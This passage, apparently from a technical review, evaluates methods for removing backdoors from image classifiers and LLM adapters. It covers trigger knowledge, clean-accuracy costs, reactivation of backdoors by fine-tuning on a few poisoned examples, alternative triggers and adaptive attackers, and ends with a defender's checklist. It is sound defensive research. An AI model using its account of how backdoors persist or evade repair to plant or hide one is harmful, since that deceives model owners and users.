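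Fu and Gao also report an ASR of 27.5% for NEEDLE on their adapter, but the edit they tested differs from NEEDLE's. Their version protects a single direction taken from clean activations and removes only the matrix's output along $u$. In the earlier example, it would turn the first column into $(2,\,0)$, which still has a component of 1.2 along $b$, whereas NEEDLE's own formula leaves none.

### How much the defender has to know about the trigger

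NEEDLE requires the exact trigger and the rule for inserting it, and the defender must be able to see the attacker's response. A scanner may supply candidate triggers. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that extracts text the model has memorised, searches it for suspicious phrases, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The tool works best on backdoors with a fixed output, like NEEDLE's insults and refusals. An approximate match might also be useful, since Microsoft found that partial versions of a trigger can activate a backdoor.

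In practice, spectral subspace filtering requires even more of the defender, who must have images containing the attack's own triggers but need not know which trigger is in which image. Chatterjee and colleagues call this a "near-oracle" assumption.

Fu and Gao claim that their edit needs no trigger. They appended six different phrases to each of 12 ordinary instructions and measured how the adapter's outputs changed. On an adapter with three triggers, they compared four sets of phrases: one with all three triggers, one with a single known trigger, one of guessed symbols such as "###", and one of polite endings such as "thank you". With every set, the edit reduced the attack success rate on 1,000 test prompts from 62% to 0.1% or less.

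The polite phrases work because of the adapter's structure. A LoRA adapter first compresses its input to a few numbers, then multiplies them by a thin matrix $B$. Suppose $B$ has singular values 5 and 2, and a phrase changes the compressed input by 1 along each input direction. The output then changes by 5 along the first output direction and by 2 along the second, so the change points within 22° of the first. Almost any phrase will therefore lead the defender to roughly the same direction, the one that $B$ amplifies most. For the polite phrases, the median cosine similarity with that direction was 0.90.

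Fu and Gao also subtract the average change before computing the SVD, which discards the shift that a difference of means would use and leaves only the variation between prompts and phrases. The procedure is closer to deleting the largest component of $B$ than to finding the trigger's effect. It can remove a backdoor that depends on that component without knowing the trigger, but it cannot detect whether a backdoor exists. On an adapter without one, it removed 23% of the norm of $B$ and much of the concise style that the adapter had learned.

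## Measuring what the repair costs on clean inputs

Fu and Gao's edit damaged an adapter that had no backdoor. Other repairs also reduce performance on clean inputs. Karim and colleagues made the broadest measurements for singular-value tuning, running Fast FIP on 45 backdoored image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Clean accuracy (ACC) fell in all 45 tests, by between 0.9 and 4.4 points.

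The table gives the average fall in attack success rate (ASR), then the average fall in ACC, both in percentage points. The paper's text swaps the two figures for Fast FIP on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast FIP | 95.86 / 2.28 | 97.51 / 1.47 | 96.10 / 3.08 | 95.44 / 2.40 |
| RNP | 92.06 / 2.95 | 93.35 / 3.15 | 92.69 / 4.58 | 89.37 / 3.66 |
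| FT-SAM | 94.29 / 4.53 | 96.07 / 3.58 | 93.91 / 5.85 | 94.80 / 4.24 |
| AWM | 90.31 / 4.42 | 94.95 / 4.26 | 90.29 / 6.98 | 90.21 / 4.77 |
| ANP | 90.34 / 4.57 | 91.03 / 6.16 | 89.77 / 7.44 | 88.38 / 5.11 |
| I-BAU | 90.75 / 4.96 | 94.12 / 3.70 | 92.97 / 5.92 | 90.54 / 5.95 |

RNP makes the network unlearn and then recover, which exposes neurons to prune. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network with sharpness-aware minimisation. AWM and I-BAU both search for input changes that act like a trigger. AWM then masks the weights that respond to these changes, while I-BAU trains the network to ignore them.

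Fast FIP did best on both measures on all four datasets, even though it used only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set as clean data, compared with 5% for I-BAU. But ANP and AWM ran at their default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

A small drop in accuracy can be a large relative increase in errors. On GTSRB, where Fast FIP lost the least accuracy, the average error rate rose from about 3.0% to 4.5%, so the repaired networks misread about 50% more signs.

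Fast FIP caused similar losses elsewhere. ACC fell by 0.5 to 2.3 points across three other architectures on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer, and by 2.6 to 4.5 points on video and 3D point clouds. On the HMDB-51 video dataset, RNP, I-BAU and AWM all kept slightly more accuracy than Fast FIP.

Karim and colleagues acknowledge that "the clean test accuracy (ACC) consistently drops for all datasets", whichever defence they use. They suggest that the network overfits to the small clean set because that set does not cover everything in the training data.

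### The cost to a model without a backdoor

Fast FIP also lowered the accuracy of networks that had no backdoor. It fell from 95.21% to 94.10% on CIFAR-10, from 97.87% to 96.76% on GTSRB, from 62.56% to 59.67% on Tiny-ImageNet and from 77.06% to 75.51% on ImageNet. The five other methods all reduced accuracy more, though I-BAU's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.12 points below Fast FIP's.

These losses matter to an owner who only suspects a backdoor, because a clean model gains nothing from the repair. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, give the average cost of repairing suspect models when a fraction $p$ of them have a backdoor:

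$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{clean}}+p\,c_{\text{backdoored}} .$$

Suppose one in 20 suspect models has a backdoor. With Fast FIP's losses on Tiny-ImageNet, the average is $0.95\times2.89+0.05\times3.08=2.90$ points, almost all of it from models that needed no repair.

Running a detector first avoids unnecessary repairs to some clean models. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and repairs the network only if one of them looks suspicious. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it still flagged 5 of the 11 networks that had no working backdoor, and repairing those five lowered their accuracy on clean inputs by 2.7 points on average.

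### Choosing the right baseline

Repair papers usually compare a backdoored network's accuracy on clean inputs before and after the repair. This is the right comparison for an owner who has only that network, but it does not separate the effect on accuracy of removing the backdoor from the effect the repair would have on any network, even one without a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, to measure how much repair lowers accuracy on clean inputs in both backdoored and clean networks. For each backdoored network, they trained a twin with the same settings and random seed but at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a backdoor. They then repaired both networks in the same way. On 11 pairs of CIFAR-10 networks attacked with BadNets, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 points in the backdoored networks and 0.13 in the twins. SAU,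 which trains the network against adversarial examples, lowered it by 1.39 points in the backdoored networks and 2.70 in the twins. Testing SAU only on backdoored networks would therefore understate how much accuracy a clean network loses.

The measured change in clean accuracy also depends on the network's starting accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning brings many poorly trained CIFAR-10 networks to roughly the same accuracy wherever they start. If that accuracy is 92%, a network that starts at 90% gains two points and one that starts at 94% loses two, and neither change measures how much removing a backdoor reduces accuracy.

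BackdoorBench, for example, trains its WaNet networks for 100 passes over the data but does not lower the learning rate until the hundredth, so training ends too early. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised the accuracy of these networks' never-poisoned counterparts by 1.84 points on average. When Xu and colleagues corrected the training schedule, the same repairs lowered accuracy by 0.78 points.

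Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers and found two that base a claim of no loss in clean accuracy on improperly trained networks. One presents TSBD, which resets suspicious weights and then fine-tunes the network. It reports an average clean accuracy (ACC) of 91.34% before repair and 91.70% after. When Xu and colleagues ran TSBD on properly trained counterparts of the WaNet networks, clean accuracy fell by 2.59 points.

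This fault should not affect Fast FIP's CIFAR-10 results, because Karim and colleagues trained those networks for 250 passes and lowered the learning rate every 100. They also applied Fast FIP to clean networks, which allows a rough comparison. On Tiny-ImageNet, the clean network lost 2.89 points of accuracy and the backdoored ones lost 3.08 on average, so Fast FIP would probably cause most of that loss in any network. On CIFAR-10, the clean network lost about half as much as the backdoored ones. The difference between clean and backdoored networks is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy lost by removing a backdoor, because there was only one clean network per dataset and it started with higher accuracy.

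When retraining from clean data is possible, the right baseline for the repaired network is a clean one. Karim and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 networks averaged 91.7% accuracy on clean inputs before Fast FIP and 89.4% after it, a loss of 2.28 points. Their clean network had 95.2%, nearly six points more than the repaired networks.

Apparent improvements need the same check. OrthoPurify raised LLaVA's captioning scores, but in Yang and colleagues' tests it also slightly improved most of the clean models, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the backdoor.

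### Where the cost grows

Fast FIP lowers clean accuracy more when the defender has few clean images. The table gives attack success rate / clean accuracy (ASR / ACC) in per cent for a BadNets network on CIFAR-10 that started at 100 / 92.96.

| Clean images | Fast FIP | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.38 / 83.82 | 10.46 / 74.10 |
| 50 | 5.91 / 86.82 | 8.51 / 83.63 |
| 100 | 4.74 / 86.90 | 7.38 / 83.71 |
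| 250 | 4.61 / 87.08 | 5.16 / 84.52 |
| 350 | 2.45 / 87.74 | 4.14 / 85.80 |
| 500 | 1.86 / 89.32 | 3.74 / 86.17 |

With one image per class, Fast FIP still removed most of the backdoor but lost 9.1 points of ACC. Karim and colleagues also tested ANP, but their main results list identical figures for ANP and I-BAU at 500 images, so one of the two is probably mislabelled.

Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that had never been backdoored. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the training data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between papers that used different amounts of clean data.

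The source of the clean images also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) examines how different kinds of clean data affect repairs, and proposes adjusting the defender's images to match what the model has learned. Karim and colleagues took their clean images from the original training set, which is about the best match possible. If a defender has to collect new images, the repaired model may lose more accuracy.

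Heavy poisoning also led to a larger drop in ACC for two of the three attacks that Karim and colleagues tested. The table shows how many points ACC fell after Fast FIP on CIFAR-10 as the poisoning rate increased.

| Attack | 10% poisoned | 25% | 35% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.64 | 2.76 | 2.55 | 2.79 |
| Blend | 1.94 | 5.59 | 5.70 | 6.91 |
| Trojan | 2.36 | 3.78 | 4.15 | 4.67 |

With half the data poisoned by Blend, ACC was already down to 83.28% before the repair. Fast FIP reduced it to 76.37%, and FT-SAM reduced it to 65.70%. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference between attacks. When they raised the poison rate from 5% to 20%, the measured drop in clean accuracy shrank for all eight repairs with BadNets, but it did not shrink in any of their four tests with Blend and another attack.

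An attacker who prepares for Fast FIP can also make the repair reduce accuracy on clean inputs (ACC) more. On the BadNets network trained with the strongest smoothness penalty, the repair lowered ACC by 5.95 points instead of 3.64.

### Wrong answers that ASR does not count

The label correction rate is the share of triggered images that the repaired network classifies correctly. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, it averaged 79% for Fast FIP, 78% for FT-SAM and 76% for plain fine-tuning.

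| Attack | ASR after Fast FIP | Correct label | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.9% | 86.8% | 11.3% |
| Blend | 0.4% | 85.6% | 14.0% |
| Composite | 14.6% | 60.6% | 24.8% |
| SIG | 0.9% | 55.2% | 43.9% |

For BadNets, the network was almost as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones (89.3% ACC). The composite attack, which builds its trigger from features of ordinary classes, was harder to undo. SIG had the second-lowest ASR of all the attacks, and an attacker could no longer choose the label, but the trigger still made the network misclassify almost half of the images.

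Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because SIG's wave pattern covers the whole image and might cause errors in a clean network too. Testing a network that never had a backdoor on the same images would show whether it does, but Karim and colleagues do not report that test.

### Checking each class

Overall accuracy can barely change even when accuracy on one class drops sharply. If one of 100 equally common classes loses 52 points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.52 points, and small gains on other classes can offset even that.

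*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) measured the accuracy of each class before and after several repairs. On CIFAR-100, ANP lowered the overall accuracy of a BadNets network by 1.91 points, but it lowered accuracy on the attacker's target class by an average of 52 points over three runs. ANP may have deleted filters that the network used both for the backdoor and to recognize that class.

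A defender has to check the accuracy of every class after a repair, because the target class does not always lose the most. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, it was never the worst-affected class. On GTSRB, I-BAU raised the overall accuracy of a network with an input-aware backdoor by 0.69 points, but accuracy on one class of traffic sign fell by 25 points.

Some of these losses are due to chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. If a repair changes whether 16 images in each class are classified correctly, with gains and losses equally likely, the net change per class has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the worst of 100 classes typically loses about 10. Plain fine-tuning's worst-class loss of 13.7 points on the BadNets network is not far above this, but a loss of 52 points is far too large to be due to chance.

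Song and colleagues did not test a method that tunes singular values, and Karim and colleagues report only overall accuracy. It is therefore unknown whether Fast FIP's average loss of two or three points is spread evenly across classes.

### Repeated runs and untouched test data

A single run cannot show whether a small difference between repairs is real, so the results should cover several backdoored networks and several random choices of clean data. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses five random selections of clean images for its main experiments. Results can vary considerably between seeds. Across the 11 seeds that Xu and colleagues used, the BadNets twins lost 2.49 points on average after ANP, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 to 4.60.

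Karim and colleagues give no such intervals, so Fast FIP's lead of 0.67 points over RNP on CIFAR-10 may not be reliable. They report the ACC after repairing SIG as 86.73%, 86.16% and 86.10% in three different tables. The figures give some idea of the variation if they come from separate runs, but Karim and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Test images should also not be used to choose the repair's settings. Karim and colleagues kept test images out of the clean set, but test results still influenced at least one setting. They used 5% of the training data for Tiny-ImageNet because smaller sets seemed to hurt clean test accuracy.

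Choosing settings based on test results can make a repair appear to reduce clean accuracy much less. BackdoorBench picks ANP's pruning threshold using the attack success rate on test images. When Xu and colleagues used a rule that doesn't depend on that rate, ANP lowered the BadNets twins' clean accuracy by 6.44 points instead of 2.49.

A defender with few clean images will struggle to measure how much accuracy the repair loses. If they repair the network with 400 images and keep 100 for testing, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, which is more than Fast FIP's average accuracy loss on CIFAR-10. Comparing accuracy on the same images before and after the repair helps, but 100 images are still too few to detect a loss in a single class.

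### Scores for language models

Karim and colleagues' only language test was English-to-German translation, scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. On clean sentences, Fast FIP lowered BLEU from 27.0 to 26.6. On triggered sentences, where a high score means the attack works, BLEU fell from 99.2 to 3.0. As with ASR, this drop does not show that the network now translates those sentences correctly.

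A chat model can lose abilities that a single task score does not measure. Removing the insult backdoor from Gemma, for example, made the model comply with more harmful requests. Tests on clean inputs should therefore cover refusals and general capabilities, as well as the task the owner fine-tuned the model to do.

A clean twin is useful here too, because without one it would be easy to blame a loss of capability on removing the backdoor when further training caused it. Xu and colleagues cite work on language models by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, who attribute the loss in their experiments to further training itself.

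### Independent tests of Fast FIP

Only Karim and colleagues appear to have published test results for Fast FIP. Dunnett and colleagues benchmarked CLP, the data-free pruning method, but not Fast FIP, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested it. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) discusses FIP in theory and predicts when it should work best. It also describes poisoning as preparing a "wide basin" in the loss, which is hard to reconcile with Karim and colleagues' view that backdoored networks sit in sharp minima.

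The original tests are broader than most. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about a fifth used ImageNet. Even broad tests need independent checks, though, because CLP reduced accuracy far more in two other teams' tests than in its developers' own.

An independent test of Fast FIP should take fairly little effort and compute. Karim and colleagues have released their code, and repairing a CIFAR-10 network takes less than half a minute, so most of the compute would go into training the backdoored networks and their clean counterparts.

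## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

An attack success rate (ASR) near zero means the original trigger no longer changes the model's final answer, but the trigger may still have an effect inside the network. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 5 and the attacker's class a score of 3, and the trigger adds 6 to the attacker's class, which then wins 9 to 5. If a repair cuts the addition from 6 to 1.9, the attacker's class loses by 0.1. The ASR on such images is zero, yet almost a third of the trigger's effect remains. A tester can detect this by recording how much the trigger changes the attacker's score.

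The number of test prompts matters too. If none of 12 prompts produces the attacker's output, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If none of 300 does, the upper limit falls to 1%. Both limits assume unrelated prompts, so 300 prompts made by adding 20 endings to each of 15 instructions give weaker evidence than 300 separate instructions.

### Retraining the repaired model

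Further training can bring back a suppressed backdoor, which is called reactivation. Fu and Gao tested for it in a November 2026 preprint, starting with their own edit, a rank-one projection with a separate direction for each matrix of a LoRA adapter. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, this edit had cut the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%, averaged over 20 phrases that included the trigger. The version with shared directions had only cut it to 24.2%, because those directions differed too much from the matrices' own directions. The average cosine similarity between them was at most 0.14, so the shared directions missed at least 98% of the energy in the trigger's effect.

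Fu and Gao then merged the repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained it on five poisoned examples. Before this training, the ASR was zero in every row. The table gives the ASR in per cent after each pass over the five examples, and the average loss on them during the first pass.

| Starting point | One pass | Two passes | Three passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-one projection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.40 |
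| Li and Kim's projection, from singular vectors | 97.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.69 |
| Li and Kim's projection, from activations | 91.7 | 100 | 100 | 0.48 |
| One direction removed from each side | 48.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.72 |
| Clean base model, never poisoned | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2.27 |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 0 | 41.7 | 100 | 3.02 |

Other single-round edits did no better. SVD truncation, which deletes the largest singular component of the adapter's output matrix, reduced the ASR to zero, but one pass restored it to 100%. The ASR also returned to between 91.7% and 100% with adapted versions of fine-pruning and ANP, and with the projected adapter after Fu and Gao rounded its weights to as few as two bits.

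These results are less alarming when compared with the clean base model, which never had a backdoor but also reached 100% ASR after two passes. Five examples are therefore enough to plant this backdoor in a clean model, and an attacker who can train the repaired model could attack a clean one almost as easily. The evidence for a leftover backdoor is the repaired model's lower loss in the first pass. Its loss of 0.40 corresponds to a probability of about 67% for each correct token, while the base model's loss of 2.27 corresponds to about 10%.

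The head start may not come entirely from the link between the trigger and the attacker's output. The repaired model could have lost that link but retained the malicious command itself, which would also make the five examples easier to learn. Training it on a new trigger for the same command would help separate these explanations, but Fu and Gao do not report such a test. Because the five examples are poisoned, the results also do not show whether ordinary fine-tuning on clean data would revive the backdoor.

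The 48.7% result is less exceptional than it looks. It comes from 50 prompts and three random seeds, while most of the other results use 12 prompts. In a separate 12-prompt experiment, what appears to be the same edit still gave an ASR of 100% after one pass, with a loss of 0.42, compared with 1.72 in the 50-prompt experiment. This large a difference suggests that the two experiments used different adapters.

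### Why some of the backdoor remains

Removing one direction leaves much of the trigger's effect in place. The largest singular component of an adapter's update held 44.6% of the update's energy on average, so deleting it leaves more than half of that energy. To see how much they had to remove, Fu and Gao repeated the two-sided projection for up to six rounds, each time removing a new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The second column shows how much of the trigger's original effect on the adapter's output remained.

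| Directions removed from each side | Effect left | ASR after one pass | ASR after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% | 100% |

The head start disappeared once about an eighth of the effect was left. Editing both sides may matter less than the total amount removed. Five rounds on the output side alone left 18.0% of the effect, and after one pass the attack succeeded on two of the 12 prompts (an ASR of 16.7%). With five two-sided rounds, it succeeded on one.

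Editing both sides has a clearer purpose if someone continues to train the same adapter instead of merging it first. Removing an output direction $u$ from the adapter's second matrix, $B$, leaves its first matrix, $A$, responding to the trigger. For an input $z$ and an error signal $g$ at the output, the gradient that can restore $u$ is proportional to

$$(u\cdot g)\,(Az)^{\top}.$$

In the repaired Qwen adapter, this gradient was nonzero in all 168 matrices. On average, it made up 3.5% of the squared gradient for $B$, about 31 times the share expected for a random direction. The main tests merged the adapter first, so the head start in those tests must come from what remained of the whole product.

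Fu and Gao also showed that comparing an adapter's singular values before and after a change is not enough to tell whether the head start is gone. They randomly rotated the output directions of the poisoned adapter, which left its overall size unchanged. After one pass, the ASR was 0%, the same as for the clean base model. In a stricter test, they rotated the clean adapter and confirmed that all its singular values stayed the same. Its resistance disappeared, and the ASR after two passes rose from 41.7% to 100%.

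### Erasing both sides and anchoring

Fu and Gao propose two-sided erasure as a remedy. It has the same form as Li and Kim's projection but removes six directions instead of one from each side, in a single step. Both sets of directions come from adding phrases to ordinary prompts, as in the rank-one projection. A rank-8 adapter that loses six dimensions has at most two left.

On Qwen2.5 0.5B, this kept the attack success rate at zero after one pass, both on 12 prompts and on 50 prompts with three seeds. But after two passes the rate reached 100%, as it did for the base model.

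The edit comes close to deleting the adapter. Judging by the published norms, only about 9% of the adapter's energy remained. The model also predicted ordinary answers almost as badly as it did with no adapter. Its perplexity on those answers (lower is better) was 24.1 after the edit, 24.6 with the adapter deleted, and 6.1 with an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples.

Benign anchoring fills the six empty dimensions with the largest components of a clean reference adapter, after removing any overlap with the remaining output directions. This lowered the perplexity to 6.5. On 12 prompts, the attack success rate was zero after one pass and 25% after two. On 50 prompts with three seeds, it was 1.3% after one pass and 43.3% after two. It reached 100% after the third pass.

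Most of this improvement probably comes from the reference adapter, which supplies about 98% of the combined adapter's energy. The reference alone had an ASR of 42.0% after two passes in the larger test, slightly lower than the anchored version. Anchoring also requires someone to train the reference first, which took 531 seconds on 1,000 examples, although Fu and Gao describe the method as training-free. With a reference trained on only 100 examples, the ASR after two passes was 81.3%, compared with 76.0% for clean training alone on the same number of examples. A defender who already has a good clean adapter could install it instead, unless the original adapter has skills worth keeping that survive in its last two dimensions.

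The protection also depends on the trigger and the model. With anchoring, the ASR after one pass was zero for all five kinds of trigger. After two passes, it was 50% for ordinary business phrases and for clauses placed before or inside the prompt, and 100% for double negatives and two-part triggers. On InternLM2.5 1.8B, the ASR with erasure alone was 100% after one pass. Fu and Gao recommend anchoring for this model but report no results for that combination.

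All of this comes from one team's preprint, which has not been peer reviewed. Most of the reactivation tests used a model with half a billion parameters, and the largest model tested had three billion. The tests covered only adapters. Fast FIP and Clean and Compact edit whole networks, and neither has a published reactivation test of this kind.

### Other inputs that set off the backdoor

A repaired model may ignore the original trigger but still respond to another one. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a backdoored network maps many patterns to the same region of its internal features. If so, other triggers could still reach that region after one is removed.

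Researchers tested image classifiers with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and input-aware backdoors. They estimated the backdoor's direction as the difference between the mean features of triggered and clean images. For each test image, they searched for a small pixel change that would make the classifier predict the attacker's class and move the features along that direction. They call this change an alternative trigger, although it works only for the image it was made for.

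The table gives ASRs in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after each of two repairs, BAN and NAD. BAN fine-tunes a network while adversarially perturbing its neurons. NAD is the distillation method compared earlier with Clean and Compact.

| Attack | BAN: original trigger | BAN: alternative | NAD: original trigger | NAD: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Blend | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
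| WaNet | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Input-aware | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

Most of the ASRs for the original triggers are close to what a clean model would have. Abad and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 models had an ASR of about 10%, which suggests that they counted images already in the target class. The alternative triggers succeeded much more often, 63% to 87% of the time, though still less than the "high (> 90%) ASR" in the paper's introduction.

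The paper does not establish whether these images use the backdoor, because Abad and colleagues tested the original triggers on clean models but did not report running their search on clean models. Clean networks can also misclassify images that have small, carefully chosen changes, known as adversarial examples. If the search succeeded 80% of the time on a clean network, the 80.9% success rate after BAN would not be evidence of a leftover backdoor.

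This is a serious concern. In their own comparison on unrepaired ResNet-18 networks, an ordinary adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 combinations of dataset and attack. Both searches had the same limit on pixel changes. The guided search moved the features further along the estimated direction, but that direction comes from comparing images the network assigns to the target class with images from all classes, so it probably also contains ordinary features of the target class.

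Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers with correct labels did not stop them from working. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they still succeeded at least 95% of the time for BadNets, Blend and WaNet. Abad and colleagues attribute this to a broad backdoor region, but ordinary vulnerability to adversarial inputs could produce the same result. They did not test any repair that edits singular values. For any repair, the fair test is to compare how often the same search succeeds on the repaired network and on a clean network trained with the same settings.

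Language models can respond to phrases close to the original trigger, even if nobody searched for them. Fu and Gao's 0.5B model had an average ASR of 60.4% across 20 phrases, although the attacker had trained only one of them. In their 3B model, the exact trigger worked every time, but the average ASR across the same phrases was only 5.4%. A tester who uses a slightly wrong trigger could therefore mistake a working backdoor for a weak one.

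### Attackers who know the repair

An attacker who knows which repair to expect can design the backdoor to resist it. Karim and colleagues tested this for Fast FIP by adding a smoothness penalty while training a BadNets network on CIFAR-10. With this penalty, the backdoored network starts the repair closer to the flat minimum that Fast FIP is meant to reach.

| Penalty | ASR before repair | ASR after | ACC before | ACC after |
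|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.86% | 92.96% | 89.32% |
| 0.05 | 95.87% | 3.61% | 92.52% | 86.91% |
| 0.1 | 87.74% | 5.37% | 92.26% | 86.14% |
| 0.5 | 76.04% | 6.95% | 91.68% | 85.73% |

The ASR after repair rose from 1.86% to 6.95%, but the attacker accepted a 24-point drop in ASR before repair to get this increase. The share of the pre-repair ASR that survived repair rose from about 2% to 9%. The exact increase is uncertain because 1.86% is one of the figures that also appears in the 2023 paper for a different method.

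This attacker exploits only the smoothness objective. Karim and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains the trigger to share singular vectors with clean inputs. A model backdoored this way would probably be harder for Fast FIP to repair. The choice of adaptive attack can matter a great deal. For example, OrthoPurify's usual threshold failed against an attacker who trained the backdoor to evade it.

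A network can also contain several backdoors. Karim and colleagues planted BadNets, Blend and Trojan triggers in the same network, and Fast FIP reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.17% when 10% of the training data was poisoned. When half the data was poisoned, the rate after Fast FIP was 4.15%.

Some backdoors stay inactive until someone compresses the network to a lower rank, as Evans and Tanner (2026) demonstrated in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*.

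### A checklist for removal

Only someone who knows the trigger can run all of these tests. If a defender doesn't know the trigger, they can plant a known backdoor in a similar clean model, repair that model with the same settings, and test it instead. If it fails, that is a good reason to reject the repair. A pass is weaker evidence that the repair worked on the suspect model, because that model's backdoor may be of a different kind.

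1. Run the trigger on the model before repairing it. If the ASR is low, the trigger or its placement may be wrong, and a low ASR after the repair would mean little.
2. Run the same trigger on several hundred separate inputs after the repair, and record the attacker's score as well as the ASR. A high ASR means that the repair failed. A low ASR with a large shift in the score means that the backdoor is suppressed but still has an effect.
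3. Check clean accuracy, including each class or skill, and look for the attacker's output on clean inputs. Lost accuracy means that the edit removed something the model needs. If the attacker's output appears without the trigger, the repair has made the model more dangerous. In one of Fu and Gao's tests, projecting only some of the layers raised the share of clean prompts that produced the malicious command from 8.3% to 66.7%.
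4. Try variants of the trigger, then search for other triggers on both the repaired model and a clean twin. If a simple variant works, the repair was too narrow. If the search succeeds more often on the repaired model than on the twin, part of the backdoor probably remains. Equal success points to ordinary adversarial weakness.
5. Merge, round or compress the model exactly as its users will, and repeat the second and third tests. If the backdoor appears only now, either the attacker designed it to survive until this step or the conversion has partly undone the repair.
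6. Train a copy of the repaired model and a copy of a clean model on the same few poisoned examples, and compare them after each short stage. If the repaired copy learns the backdoor faster, it has probably kept part of it. If both learn equally fast, this test has found no leftover backdoor. Delete both copies afterwards.
7. Before relying on the method for other models, test it against an attacker who knows how it works and can adjust the backdoor to its settings. If the ASR stays high, the method depends on a feature of the backdoor that attackers can avoid, and its results on standard attacks overstate the protection.
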